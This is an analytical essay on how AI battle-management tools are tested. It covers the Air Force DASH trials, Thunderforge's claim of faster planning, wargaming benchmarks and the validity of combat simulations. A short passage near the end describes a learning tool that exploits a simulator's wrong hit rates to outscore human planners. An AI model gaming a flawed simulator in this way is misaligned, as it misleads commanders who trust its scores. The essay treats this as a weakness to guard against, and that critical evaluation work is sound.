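In each two-week trial, teams of programmers built software for one step in battle management, the work of directing aircraft, sensors and weapons during a fight. Air battle managers then tried the software in a simulated battle. The Air Force kept the trials unclassified so that companies could take part without waiting months for permission to use secret networks.

| | DASH-1 (April) | DASH-2 (July) | DASH-3 (September) |
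|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide which actions are possible, permissible and desirable | Choose the best weapon system for each target | Draft COAs, including routes and supporting aircraft |
| Software teams | 4 industry, 1 military | 6 industry, 1 military | 6 industry, 1 military |
| Military participants | US and Canadian | US | US, Canadian and British |
| Time limit | Not reported | One hour for about 20 problems | One hour |
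| Reported quality | Software errors "on par" with human ones | Accuracy on par with humans; one tool about 70% valid | Best tool 97% viable, humans 48% |

The fullest account of DASH-1 is *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, by Henley (2025), an Air Force public affairs writer. The battle managers worked through one scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with the new software. In the initial analysis, average decision time fell sevenfold and the software produced three times as many valid solutions. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* summarises this as more decisions with no loss of quality.

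Some of the gain may come from practice rather than the software. By the second scenario, the battle managers had already practised on the first, and they had been helping the programmers refine the tools. The organisers could have separated the two effects by giving half the crews the software first.

For DASH-2, the programmers had to write software that ranks the available weapon systems for each target. The options went well beyond Air Force aircraft to include Army missile defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities, according to *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, by a DefenseScoop reporter who watched part of the event. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly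 20 problems in an hour.

Officials and reporters have given different figures for the speed of the DASH-2 software. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, told DefenseScoop that it made recommendations 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude, another member of the project, said the software produced ten COAs in about eight seconds, while human staff took 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) used his numbers to calculate a 400-fold advantage per COA. By the same numbers, the software produced its first set of COAs 120 times faster than the staff produced theirs.

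The counts of options don't match either. The department says the software generated 30 times more options than human-only teams, which implies about 200 human options in the hour. A staff that writes three COAs every 16 minutes would produce about 11 in that time. The counts may differ because one is of single weapon-target pairings and the other of larger plans, or because several crews contributed to the 200. Anyone who quotes one of these ratios should say what was counted.

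There is much less evidence on quality. The department says the software is as accurate as humans but gives no human figure. It also says a single change to one algorithm would have raised the validity of the software's recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The higher figure is an estimate, and only a run of the repaired tool on new problems could confirm it.

General Claude's account was more cautious than the press release. He told reporters that the COAs "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Cloud can hide a target from an infrared sensor, so a weapon that suits the target may still be useless in those conditions. He blamed the two-week schedule, which he said left no time to build in checks and balances.

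DASH-3 required more complete plans. A bomber may be able to approach a target from several directions, and each approach needs its own refuelling aircraft, jamming and attacks on air defences. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that the tools drafted such plans in under a minute and that the best reached "97% viability and tactical validity". People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

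The shift from parity in July to a two-to-one lead in DASH-3 in September doesn't show that the software improved, because the task had changed and the standard of judging may have too. The comparison may also have changed. The final demonstrations in DASH-2 compared people working alone with people using software, whereas the DASH-3 figures compare machine-generated plans with human ones. The DASH-3 figures therefore don't show how often a person using the software would have produced a viable plan, which is how the Air Force intends the software to be used.

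### Who decided what was viable

Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* identifies the DASH-3 judges or says whether they knew which plans came from software. An officer who knew might score a tool's plans generously after spending two weeks helping to build it, or harshly out of dislike for the idea. Removing the names from the plans might not hide which ones came from software, because a plan that lists every fuel stop in perfect order probably wasn't written by a person. Someone would also need to put all the plans into the same format before the judges saw them.

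The Air Force combined testing and development in a follow-on trial in May 2026. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley) reports that the airmen and Space Force personnel who operated the tools also served as "expert evaluators", while programmers sat behind them and made changes in response. This is a good way to improve software quickly, but it makes the scores less reliable because the evaluators helped design the product they were judging. DASH-3 may have used separate judges, but the Air Force would need to say so before readers could rely fully on that trial's 97% figure.

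The standard used to score the plans matters as much as who scores them. All participants in DASH-3 received spreadsheets of data on missiles and jammers, including each one's probability of defeating a given target. If the judges checked the plans against those spreadsheets, a program that read them correctly would have a large advantage. The judges would also miss any errors in the spreadsheets.

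Henley reports that the DASH simulations could not fully include weather, so organisers announced effects such as airfield closures by hand. General Claude cited a failure to account for cloud in DASH-2. A trial with simplified weather is not a strong test of whether the programmers have fixed that kind of mistake, because a tool could score 97% without ever having to choose between an infrared and a radar-guided weapon under cloud.

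Ohlund also said his team observed no hallucinations, or facts invented by the AI model. That is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out errors like the infrared one. Every statement in that plan about the weapon and the target may be true, but the plan fails because it leaves out the weather.

### Was it a fair comparison?

Ohlund gave most of the reasons to doubt the human score in his interview with Breaking Defense. The Air Force deliberately took the participants outside their normal training and gave them an hour to solve problems that spanned air, space, sea and cyberspace. It also put them under pressure because it wanted realistic conditions. Most of the participants knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

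The human planners were also working without their usual systems. Real command networks and weapons data are classified, so the trial used unclassified approximations. People who knew the true figures for their own aircraft had to get used to planning with substitutes, an adjustment the software didn't need to make.

The problems ranged from standard tasks, such as planning an airstrike, to obscure ones, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel adrift at sea. An average over all of them can hide how much the software helps with each type, which is what a commander most needs to know. Suppose, as an invented example, that a staff wrote viable plans for 75% of familiar problems and 21% of unfamiliar ones. With equal numbers of each, its average would be 48%. The software might then offer a modest improvement on airstrikes and a much larger one on drifting ships. The Air Force could show whether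 the benefit differed in this way by publishing the scores for each type of problem.

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the company behind the winning software had put all the data into a standard form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written parts of the briefing. The 97% score therefore reflects both the program and its programmers' preparation. How much this matters depends on the data. A military could clean its tables of missile ranges in peacetime and reuse them for years, but it could not clean new intelligence reports in advance, and those might arrive late, contradict one another or use unfamiliar names for the same unit.

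### The best of six tools

Choosing the best tool after seeing the scores favours tools that scored well by luck, just as picking the top scorer among many simulated plans favours plans that did. The published comparison sets the best of six companies' tools against typical human performance.

Suppose that six tools are each truly 80% valid and that judges score 20 plans from each. The chance that a given tool gets 19 or more right is

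20 × 0.8¹⁹ × 0.2 + 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.069

or about 7%. The chance that all six fall short is (1 − 0.069)⁶ ≈ 0.65, so there is about a 35% chance that at least one scores 95% or better. On average, the winner would score about 91%. A buyer who took that tool home would get 80%, the same as from any of the others.

Luck affects scores less when a test includes more plans. If each plan either passes or fails, a score that rounds to 97% requires at least 29 plans. If the judges scored 30 independent plans per tool, the chance that at least one of the six tools got 29 or more right would fall to about 6%.

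But plans from the same program are not independent. In DASH-2, 6,000 solutions to 20 problems meant about 300 per problem, and one mistake in the code could spoil hundreds of them. If the tool that scored 70% was one of the two that produced 6,000 solutions, a single fault caused at least 1,200 bad ones. When judging how a tool will handle new problems, the number of problems is often a better guide to the sample size than the number of plans.

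But luck cannot explain the whole gap with humans. If each of the six tools really produced valid plans only 48% of the time, the chance that at least one would score 19 or more out of 20 is below one in 10,000. And if the Air Force had reported the best of six human crews, each with that same 48% rate and scored on 20 plans, that crew would have scored a little over 60% on average. The best tool was probably better than these people at these problems, but its true rate of valid plans may be well below 97%.

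The Air Force could cheaply check whether the winning tool would do as well again by running it on new problems. It could also publish the losing tools' scores, which a military needs when deciding whether to buy from this industry. Breaking Defense reports only that "at least one" algorithm made fewer errors than the humans, so the others may have been nearly as good as the winner or worse than the humans.

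### The Air Force's case

The trial was less lopsided than the criticisms can make it sound. Both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the scenario was new to both. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, while the best tools retained everything. In war, tired people will also face unfamiliar problems and have too much to read, so an advantage under those conditions is a real military advantage. A trial that gave experts routine tasks and plenty of time would instead be unfair to the tools.

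The tools may also widen the range of plans that people consider. After DASH-2, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft when he needs to investigate something, though a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. Counting viable plans doesn't measure this benefit, because both options would count as viable.

Speed is the strongest part of the case for AI planning tools. Suppose each human attempt at a plan takes 19 minutes and succeeds 48% of the time, and somebody can recognise a viable plan immediately. The staff would need an average of 19 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 40 minutes to produce a viable plan. An equally accurate tool that took one minute per attempt would need about two. If a missile launcher will drive away in ten minutes, the tool is far more useful.

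This argument assumes that somebody can quickly recognise a viable plan, which is doubtful when the errors are subtle and there are thousands of options. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's battle-network programme, favours restricted uses in which operators have a good intuition about what the results should look like. DASH-3 gave battle managers problems that many of them lacked that intuition for, so they were probably least able to check the AI's help where they most needed it.

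The Air Force did not present the trials as proof that the tools were ready. Ohlund said that none of the six was fit for operational use, and that drafting COAs is only one of 13 steps in producing an executable plan. If software performed each step correctly 97% of the time, and errors were independent and uncaught, it would get all 13 steps right only 67% of the time. Errors also accumulate when human staffs plan, but those staffs have had more practice at noticing when an earlier step has gone wrong.

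The May 2026 trial began to test such a chain. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes three programs from different teams working in sequence. The first identified possible actions, the second matched weapons and other capabilities to them, and the third wrote the COAs. One captain said his team used to need 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now complete five or six in that time. Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way but early trends showed much faster decisions. A viability figure for the whole chain would show whether errors accumulate, but he did not give one.

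Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes another sprint, in which a Space Force officer led the crew. The rules of engagement changed during the scenario's battle, and software measured each run in real time so that vendors and operators could see the tools' effect. This is better than relying on participants' impressions, but Henley calls the measurements "process execution metrics" and reports no scores for the plans. The public evidence on plan quality therefore still rests largely on two percentages from September 2025.

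### The 36% claim for Thunderforge

Thunderforge, the Pentagon planning project that Scale AI works on, is meant for larger decisions than matching aircraft to targets. According to DefenseScoop (2025), it is supposed to draft operations plans and orders, run automated wargames of courses of action and compare their risks. The claim that it makes planning 36% faster therefore concerns headquarters staffs who plan over days or weeks.

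Scale AI advertises that customers can "compress strategic and operational planning time by 36%", under a headline about testing more COAs. That claim is broader than the test that produced the figure, which covered only mission analysis, the early step in which a staff works out what its orders require and what obstacles it faces. A staff normally develops its COAs after mission analysis, so time saved in mission analysis is not evidence of time saved in COA development.

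The difference could be large. If a staff spends eight hours of a 40-hour planning cycle on mission analysis, cutting that step by 36% saves just under three hours, or 7% of the cycle. The two phrases in the advertisement also describe different savings. Work that takes ten hours would take 6.4 if the time fell by 36%, but about 7.4 if the staff became 36% faster.

The test apparently considered quality, since the news item about it described the assisted teams' work as at least as good as the control groups'. That is more informative than a speed figure alone, and having control groups is a strength. But "at least as good" could mean that judges preferred the assisted teams' work, or only that the test was small and found no difference. With four teams on each side, for example, even a serious loss of quality might not be clear from the results.

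Even a perfect result on mission analysis would show only that a staff understood its task, not that the plan it went on to write was good. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* reports that the American command for the Pacific intended to use Thunderforge to help assess courses of action in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy. That use is much closer to whole planning, but the article gives no results.

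### Benchmarks with exam questions

Researchers outside government usually can't recruit battle managers, so they test AI models on fixed sets of problems called benchmarks. One advantage over the trials is that every model gets the same problems and the researchers publish how they score the answers.

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to recommend what to do in 136 tactical scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with names and places disguised. The researchers used a scoring guide to award points for choice of targets, use of resources, timing and protection of the force, then converted the points to a scale from 0 to 1. They separately measured how often each model's recommendations complied with the laws of war when a legal constraint applied.

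Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came first in every category. It averaged 0.95 when the two sides were roughly equal in strength and 0.76 when one side outnumbered the other by more than three to one. In the unequal fights, models often proposed withdrawing too early or making attacks they lacked the forces to carry out. Every model did better in open country than in cities, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 0.94 and 0.80 respectively. A model's average score could therefore change considerably with the choice of scenarios.

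Claude Opus 4.6 complied with 92% of the legal constraints. The worst model, a small one that can run on a laptop, complied with 31%, and this fell to 7.5% after the researchers compressed it to use less memory. Armed forces may want compressed models for units with poor communications, but they cannot assume that test results for the full-sized version apply to the compressed one. Newer models have replaced those at the top of the table, so the exact scores matter less than these differences between conditions.

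Li and colleagues averaged tactical quality scores from three AI judges (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2) that were also among the nine contestants, which could have affected the ranking. Two of them took the top two places, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and DeepSeek-V3.2 led the large open-source models. They may have done well because they were the strongest models, which would also be a good reason to choose them as judges. But a judge that added 0.1 to the scores of its own plans would raise their average by about 0.03, and GPT-5.4 Pro led Gemini by only 0.01 to 0.04 in each type of scenario.

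Li and colleagues tried to limit such bias by having the judges follow checklists written by military lawyers. This is sensible for legal questions but less convincing for tactics, because a lawyer may not know when to commit a reserve. Nobody carries out the plans, even in a simulation, so a plan could satisfy every item on the checklist and still fail for a reason the checklist omits.

*WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people. Its roughly 1,200 questions come from a Chinese wargaming platform with more than 400,000 recorded games, and cover reading the situation, understanding the opponent and choosing a policy. About 150 volunteers took part, ranging from beginners to national-level players and military instructors.

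In the first part, which uses multiple-choice questions about battlefield images and reports, people scored 79.9 and the best model, Doubao-v1, scored 58.2. The gap was widest on questions that required assessing the overall situation, where people scored 85.9 and the best model 37.5. These were vision models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would very likely narrow the gap.

The winning tool in DASH-3 received cleaned tables and translated text, and it beat the staff easily. The models in WGSR-Bench lost badly when they had to work out from images where the units stood and who held the advantage. The models, tasks and people all differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a buyer should ask how information reaches a tool before relying on its score. WARBENCH partly tests the effect of input on performance. Li and colleagues also deleted between 20% and 80%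 of the sentences in each scenario, and they report that performance degraded severely as they removed information.

Neither benchmark comes close to testing campaign planning. Multiple-choice questions supply options that a staff would have to think of itself. WARBENCH lets a model write its own answer, but Li and colleagues deliberately cut large wars down to local engagements with fixed boundaries and short time spans. For example, they took only the Handan campaign of 1945 from the Chinese civil war. This makes the answers easier to score, but it removes many of the hardest decisions in a long war, such as whether to accept a defeat in one place to save ammunition for another. The benchmark questions also stay the same whatever the model answered before, so they don't capture how a poor decision in the first week of a campaign changes the problems that arise in the second.

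### Which claims about quality the trials support

The DASH trials measured only viability, one of the five things that "good" can mean. DASH-3 gives reasonable evidence that, with clean data and a short deadline, at least one tool drafted viable plans more often than a stressed and partly inexperienced staff. It doesn't show that the same tool would beat a full headquarters with its own specialists and data. The Thunderforge figure supports a claim about speed in one part of planning. WARBENCH adds evidence on legality, which a commander would also want to check.

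Consistency would be easy to test, since a tool that answers in seconds could attempt the same 20 problems a hundred times. The published DASH results include no such test. They count valid options, not the results of simulated battles. They also don't show how the plans would do against an adapting enemy, because a plan can pass a viability check before the enemy has made a move.

The Air Force seems to recognise this limit. Ohlund told Henley that the latest sprint included experiments with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. He wants future trials to pose ambiguous problems in which people must weigh trade-offs and "there is no perfect answer". Viability scores will help little with such problems, because every option may be viable.

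## Whether combat simulations can serve as the test

To help a staff choose among viable weapons mixes or force structures, analysts usually run the same imaginary war in a combat simulation with each candidate force and see which does better. This makes the simulation the test, but hardly anyone has checked the accuracy of simulations of large campaigns. Probasco and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Minguela-Castro, Heradio and Cerrada as evidence that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated.

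### From one missile to a whole campaign

An engagement model simulates a small fight, such as one missile against one ship. It might calculate when the ship's radar detects the missile, how long the crew has to respond, and whether an interceptor arrives in time. A campaign model simulates weeks of fighting across a region. Analysts enter each side's units, supplies, and general plan, and the program advances in steps of perhaps half a day. At each step it works out which forces meet, calculates their losses, moves the front line, subtracts fuel and ammunition, and starts the next step with the surviving forces.

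A campaign involves too many shots to simulate one by one, so the program relies on summaries. It may give a whole division a single score for combat power, or take a daily loss rate from an engagement model. The effects of small errors in these summaries grow over time. A force of 1,000 aircraft that loses 2% of its remaining strength each day has 545 left after 30 days. If the true rate is 3%, it has 401 left.

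Engineers can check the physics in an engagement model by firing real weapons on a range, though some physics is much harder to model. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) compares three uses of simulation in weapons testing. The simulation of an anti-tank weapon had the most complicated physics, because the damage depends on where a fast-moving piece of metal strikes the tank. Testers who doubt its results can still check them by firing at more tanks.

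A navy can fire fifty missiles and count the hits, but it cannot have an enemy admiral decide fifty times whether to attack tonight or wait for reinforcements. RAND said in 1992 that work on validation had paid too little attention to models of command decisions. A campaign model has to represent many such decisions, and each one changes which forces meet next.

### Lanchester's square and linear laws

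Many campaign models calculate losses with variations on equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed in 1914. In these equations, x and y are the numbers of units on the two sides, a and b are the effectiveness of each unit on those sides, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which x and y change.

Square law: dx/dt = −by, dy/dt = −ax

Linear law: dx/dt = −bxy, dy/dt = −axy

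Under the square law, a side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it. This suits a fight in which everyone can see the enemy, aim, and switch to a new target after destroying the last one. Under the linear law, a side's losses also depend on how many targets it presents. This suits artillery firing into a wood where infantry are hiding, since a shell is more likely to hit somebody when there are more infantry in the wood.

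Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives a quantity that stays constant throughout the battle. It is ax² − by² under the square law and ax − by under the linear law. If both sides fight to the end, the winner is therefore the side that starts with the larger value of effectiveness times number squared under the square law, or of effectiveness times number under the linear law.

A defence ministry faces a hypothetical enemy with 100 units, each of effectiveness 1. For the same money, the ministry could buy 150 units of effectiveness 0.5 (option Many) or 80 units of effectiveness 1.5 (option Few).

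| | Strength under the square law | Result | Strength under the linear law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | 1 × 100² = 10,000 | | 1 × 100 = 100 | |
| Many | 0.5 × 150² = 11,250 | Wins with 50 units left | 0.5 × 150 = 75 | Loses; enemy has 25 left |
| Few | 1.5 × 80² = 9,600 | Loses; enemy has 20 left | 1.5 × 80 = 120 | Wins with 13 units left |

The weapons are the same in both columns, but the ministry should buy Many if the square law holds and Few if the linear law does.

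Analysts also use intermediate laws, in which a side's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the nth power of its numbers. Many beats the enemy only if n is above about 1.71, and Few only if n is below about 1.82. An analyst who knows only that n is between 1 and 2 has no basis for choosing between Many and Few.

A long war would probably include both kinds of fighting. Even a modern campaign model, though far more elaborate than either pair of equations, needs some rule for how losses depend on numbers. That rule can favour large cheap forces or small expensive ones before anybody enters data on a particular weapon. Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver, in *Combat Modeling Issues*, complain that modellers too often used "Lanchester" and similar labels as litmus tests instead of discussing how combat works.

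### Fitting the laws to real battles

J. H. Engel published the best-known early test in 1954, in *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*. He took American casualty records from the 1945 US Marine attack on Japanese-held Iwo Jima and looked for two effectiveness values, one for each side, that would make the square law reproduce them. He found values that fit the records closely. By his figures, each Japanese defender was about five times as effective as each American, which is plausible for soldiers fighting from tunnels and bunkers.

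Engel had no daily record of Japanese losses, however, so he could check the equations day by day only for the American side. He also chose the two values using the same battle on which he tested the equations. His result shows that the square law can describe Iwo Jima, but a planner in 1944 would have needed the two values before the battle.

Jerome Bracken's *Lanchester Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1995) used better data, the daily records historians had compiled for both sides of the German offensive of December 1944. Bracken concluded that the linear law fitted, but other researchers using the same records arrived at different laws.

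Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes explained the disagreement in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004), which added daily data from the 1943 tank battle at Kursk. They found that many different Lanchester equations fitted about equally well. None of the basic laws fitted particularly well or consistently did better than the others. This may be partly because armies seldom fight to the last unit. If both forces shrink by a tenth, daily losses should fall by 10% under the square law and 19% under the linear law. Bad weather or a pause to bring up ammunition could easily hide a difference of that size.

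Lucas and Turkes concluded that the choice of basic law hardly matters, because with the right coefficients any of them will give about the same result. This is true for describing a past battle but not for choosing a force, because the buyer has to estimate effectiveness first and then change the numbers. Many and Few differ in numbers by a factor of almost two, so the choice between them depends on the part of the law that these battles did not determine.

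### Forecasts before the 1991 Gulf War

The Gulf War is a rare case in which analysts could compare published casualty forecasts with the result. The Dupuy Institute, a research group that builds combat models from historical data, cites several. In December 1990, Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution estimated that the United States would suffer roughly 3,300 to 16,000 casualties, including 1,000 to 4,100 dead. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, writing in the *Chicago Tribune* just before the bombing began, expected fewer than 1,000 American deaths. Iraqi forces and battlefield accidents killed 148 Americans, and another 467 were wounded in action.

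Mearsheimer was right, though his limit was well above the actual figure. Even the low end of Epstein's range was about seven times too high. Both men expected the United States to win, so a test that checked only who won would have scored both predictions as correct. Losses matter more to someone choosing between two weapons mixes that would both win.

Adjusting a model until it reproduced the Gulf War would not necessarily improve it. Iraq's air force barely fought, so the adjusted model might predict victories with few losses even against an enemy whose air force does fight. A single war also cannot show whether a model overestimates losses against every opponent or only against this one.

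### The "base of sand"

*The Base of Sand Problem* (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991) is the best-known criticism of American combat modelling. Davis worked at RAND, and Blumenthal was a consultant to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Their paper grew out of a workshop of people who had built and used military models. They argued that the Pentagon was enthusiastic about faster computers and networked games but took much too little interest in whether the models were right.

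In one of their examples, from 1989, NATO was considering deep cuts and policymakers asked how few divisions could still cover the front. Estimates ranged from 15 to 45, and the analysts presenting them did not at first discuss the uncertainty or acknowledge that their estimates contradicted one another. Neither modern experiments nor credible detailed simulations supported the rules of thumb behind the estimates.

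In another example, officers disagreed over whether the A-10, an aircraft built to attack tanks and support ground troops, should be the first or the last aircraft to go in any cuts. Campaign models could not resolve the dispute because most or all of them left out known effects of air power, and the omissions varied from model to model. In November 1990, when the United States was considering a ground offensive to free Kuwait, most analysts' models dealt almost entirely with defence.

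Some models also produced false lessons. Officers wrongly concluded from theatre-level games that an attack fails without a big advantage in numbers, because the models underestimated the effects of surprise, fast manoeuvre and flank attacks. Scoring systems that reduced each division to a number always made light infantry look bad, although more detailed analysis of terrain could show that it was highly cost-effective for certain missions. An AI tool that designed a force to maximise those scores would eliminate light infantry even if it made no calculation errors.

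Adding detail to the models did not solve the problem. Davis and Blumenthal say that funders favoured models that simulated individual weapons, which multiplied the number of uncertain inputs. The results included loss rates far higher than any historians had observed. Organisations also accepted new models for reasons unrelated to war, such as because they gave the same answers as the old ones but faster, or because they agreed with the most senior officer's impressions.

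The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) traces the complaint to 1975, when John Stockfisch of RAND called for a major shift of talent from building models to collecting evidence. The complaint continued after 1991. *Issues and Challenges in Validating Military Simulation Models* (Elmer, 1995) cites a Defense Department audit which found that 95% of the models and simulations inspected had not gone through structured validation. A model can be accurate without having been properly validated, so this doesn't mean that 95% of them were wrong.

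This evidence is more than thirty years old, and some of the faults have surely been fixed. Modellers also dispute the charge. In 2018 Jonathan Alt, Christopher Morey and Larry Larimer published an article in *Phalanx*, a military operations research journal, partly to rebut a post on the subject by The Dupuy Institute. But the 2022 review that Probasco and colleagues cite found the same basic gap, so a buyer should ask for a model's validation record rather than assume one exists.

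### When validation is possible

Some combat models remain unvalidated because nobody paid for the work, but others may be impossible to validate. Hodges and Dewar's *Is it you or your model talking?* sets out four conditions that a situation must meet before a predictive model of it can be validated. A missile test comes close to meeting them, but a military campaign largely does not.

| Condition | Missile against a ship | Thirty-day campaign |
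|---|---|---|
| People can observe and measure the situation | Yes, with instruments on a range | Partly; enemy losses and intentions often stay unknown |
| Its structure stays constant over time | Yes, until either side changes its equipment | No; both sides change tactics during the war |
| It stays constant when conditions outside the model vary | Testers can check, for example by firing in rough seas | Unlikely; leadership or morale may decide the result |
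| It can supply ample data for predictive tests | Yes, at a price | No; few wars are comparable |

Davis and Blumenthal thought that a more solid foundation was feasible, though extremely hard to build. They wanted a new Pentagon office to sponsor historical research, experiments and comparisons between models. This work could improve parts of a campaign model, such as its estimate of how quickly a division can move on bad roads, but future enemies might still behave differently from past ones. They accepted this limit. They described military science as a social science and thought that even the word "validation" might suggest too much precision.

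### What an unvalidated model can still do

Analysts can reasonably reply that they have to advise the government somehow, and that using a model at least makes them write down their assumptions. They often need only a ranking of the options. If a simulation makes every option look 20% better than it is, the best option still comes first.

Errors cancel in this way only when they affect all the options equally. That is plausible for two versions of the same missile, since a mistake about the enemy's radar would probably help or hurt both, but not for Many and Few, since a mistake about the law helps one and hurts the other. A buyer can rely less on errors cancelling when the candidate forces differ more, as they tend to in the biggest decisions about force structure.

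Hodges (1991) gives a more careful defence in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*. He calls a model "bad" if it is grossly implausible in some respect, if data contradict it, or if nobody has been able to test it, and he puts most combat models in this class. He thinks such models have legitimate uses, as long as the argument doesn't depend on the model being true.

One use of a combat simulation is to reject ideas that fail even under overly favourable conditions. A colleague of Hodges at RAND valued a simulation called JANUS for this use. Weapons in JANUS work as advertised, so real combat would be harder on a new weapon. If an exotic weapon fails even in JANUS, the army can reject it, provided somebody shows that the model's errors all favour the weapon. Hodges warns that this gets harder to show as the model becomes more complicated. Success in JANUS doesn't show that the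 weapon is worth buying, because the favourable conditions may explain the result.

A second use is to find conclusions on which competing models agree. If the ministry could afford only 60 of the expensive units, their strength would be 90 under the linear law and 5,400 under the square law, and they would lose to the enemy under both. If the 150 cheap units had an effectiveness of 0.7, their strengths would be 105 and 15,750, and they would win under both. The ministry could act on either result without knowing which law was right, provided it trusted the other inputs. Bigelow and Davis (2003), in *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, argue that a model can be valid for such exploration even when its data are too uncertain for prediction. The robust decision making that RAND applied to munitions relies on the same idea.

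An unvalidated model can also suggest things to investigate, but Hodges insists that it can only suggest them. He imagines a research team that prepares briefing charts with blanks, has his fifteen-year-old nephew fill in the numbers, and discards every set it can't explain. He argues that the remaining charts would have the same logical standing as charts from a combat model. The comparison is a little unfair to models built from sound components, but it fits a common practice. By Hodges's account, people usually validated a combat model by checking whether its output looked reasonable and changing the model if it didn't.

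Even as a source of suggestions, a model can mislead if its results are unstable. Hodges describes research by Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa on simple attrition models in which a side withdraws once the odds against it pass a threshold. Tiny changes in some inputs produced very different outcomes. In such a model, a force of 501 tanks might lose a war that a force of 500 wins. Analysts can check for this by running each candidate force many times with slightly different starting numbers. If the ranking keeps changing, a single run of each does not show which force is better.

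### How the Pentagon compares forces without AI

An AI tool only has to be better than the analysis officials use now. *Defense Strategy* (2019), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined the analysis that senior Pentagon leaders were receiving on force structure. It found that the department had difficulty agreeing on a common starting point, that the services' analyses largely supported the status quo, and that there was no way to compare options.

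Inside Defense's *Pentagon calls for 'urgent change,' but lacks strategic analysis process* quotes GAO's explanation for the second finding. The services were reluctant to conduct or share "boundary-pushing analyses" because they feared putting their own forces at risk. Officials also said they typically did not spend their limited resources testing assumptions or exploring alternatives unless senior leaders told them to. So typically nobody would have checked whether a choice like Many or Few depended on the assumed law.

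According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, the Pentagon set up a process in 2002, later called Support for Strategic Analysis, to give leaders a shared basis for decisions on strategy, budgets and force structure. In 2016, RAND's *Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense* recommended replacing that process. RAND wanted simpler analysis that leaders could understand, with less effort spent on detailed baseline scenarios and more on forces that could adapt.

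GAO asked the department to update its analytic products, direct the services to explore a range of alternative forces, and establish a way to analyse force structure jointly. The department agreed and said work had begun. After the old process ended, the department developed a set of joint force operating scenarios, which would answer the complaint about a common starting point. But the War on the Rocks article still urged a new administration to codify the arrangement, and shared scenarios do not by themselves make a service examine options that threaten its budget.

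The human baseline is therefore weakest in an area where computers are strong. A tool could run thousands of alternatives for less than a service now spends on a few, and show which assumptions each result depends on. But the service would still have a motive to defend its existing forces. Officials who want to keep a particular aircraft could give the tool only options that include it, or a scenario in which it does well, and then cite the result as support for keeping it.

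Better analysis would still need a theory of combat. In 1980 GAO judged that the scientific understanding of how conventional forces perform in war was "in a relatively primitive state". Running more cases shows what a theory implies but does not test whether the theory is correct.

### Training and testing on the same simulator

A simulator's errors do more damage when an AI tool learns from the simulator. Suppose a budget will buy 100 drones or 20 missiles, and each hit destroys one target. The simulator gives each drone a 40% chance of hitting and each missile 80%, so the drones destroy 40 targets on average and the missiles 16. A tool that learns by trial and error will soon choose drones. If jamming cuts the drones' real chance to 10%, they will destroy only 10 targets on average in war, six fewer than the missiles would. In the simulator, the tool would still outscore a staff that chose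 missiles.

Rerunning the simulation with new random numbers would expose a plan that was just lucky, but not this mistake, because the wrong hit rate is the same in every run. More training doesn't help either, since the program gets better at exploiting the error. A human staff using the same simulator could make the same mistake, but an optimiser examines far more options and is more likely to find the one the simulator overrates most.

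A smarter simulated enemy solves only part of the problem. Huang and colleagues report that their predictive opponent raised the average suppression rate by 31.8% compared with a traditional rule-based test. They present this as a stricter way to find weaknesses in plans, and it probably is stricter than using an enemy that follows a fixed script. But both the plans and the opponent run in the same simulator, ACTS, which also determines whether each shot hits. If its hit rates are wrong, a plan can beat even the smartest opponent in ACTS and still fail in real combat.

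Hodges dealt with the same problem in an Air Force program called DRIVE, which scheduled repairs of aircraft parts. DRIVE's internal model treated part failures as more predictable than decades of data showed them to be. Testing the program against that model would have made the test as easy as possible. Its developers could avoid this because the Air Force put a prototype into a real repair depot, where early results suggested it worked as claimed. The false model did not matter much, since managers could see whether the right parts were ready.

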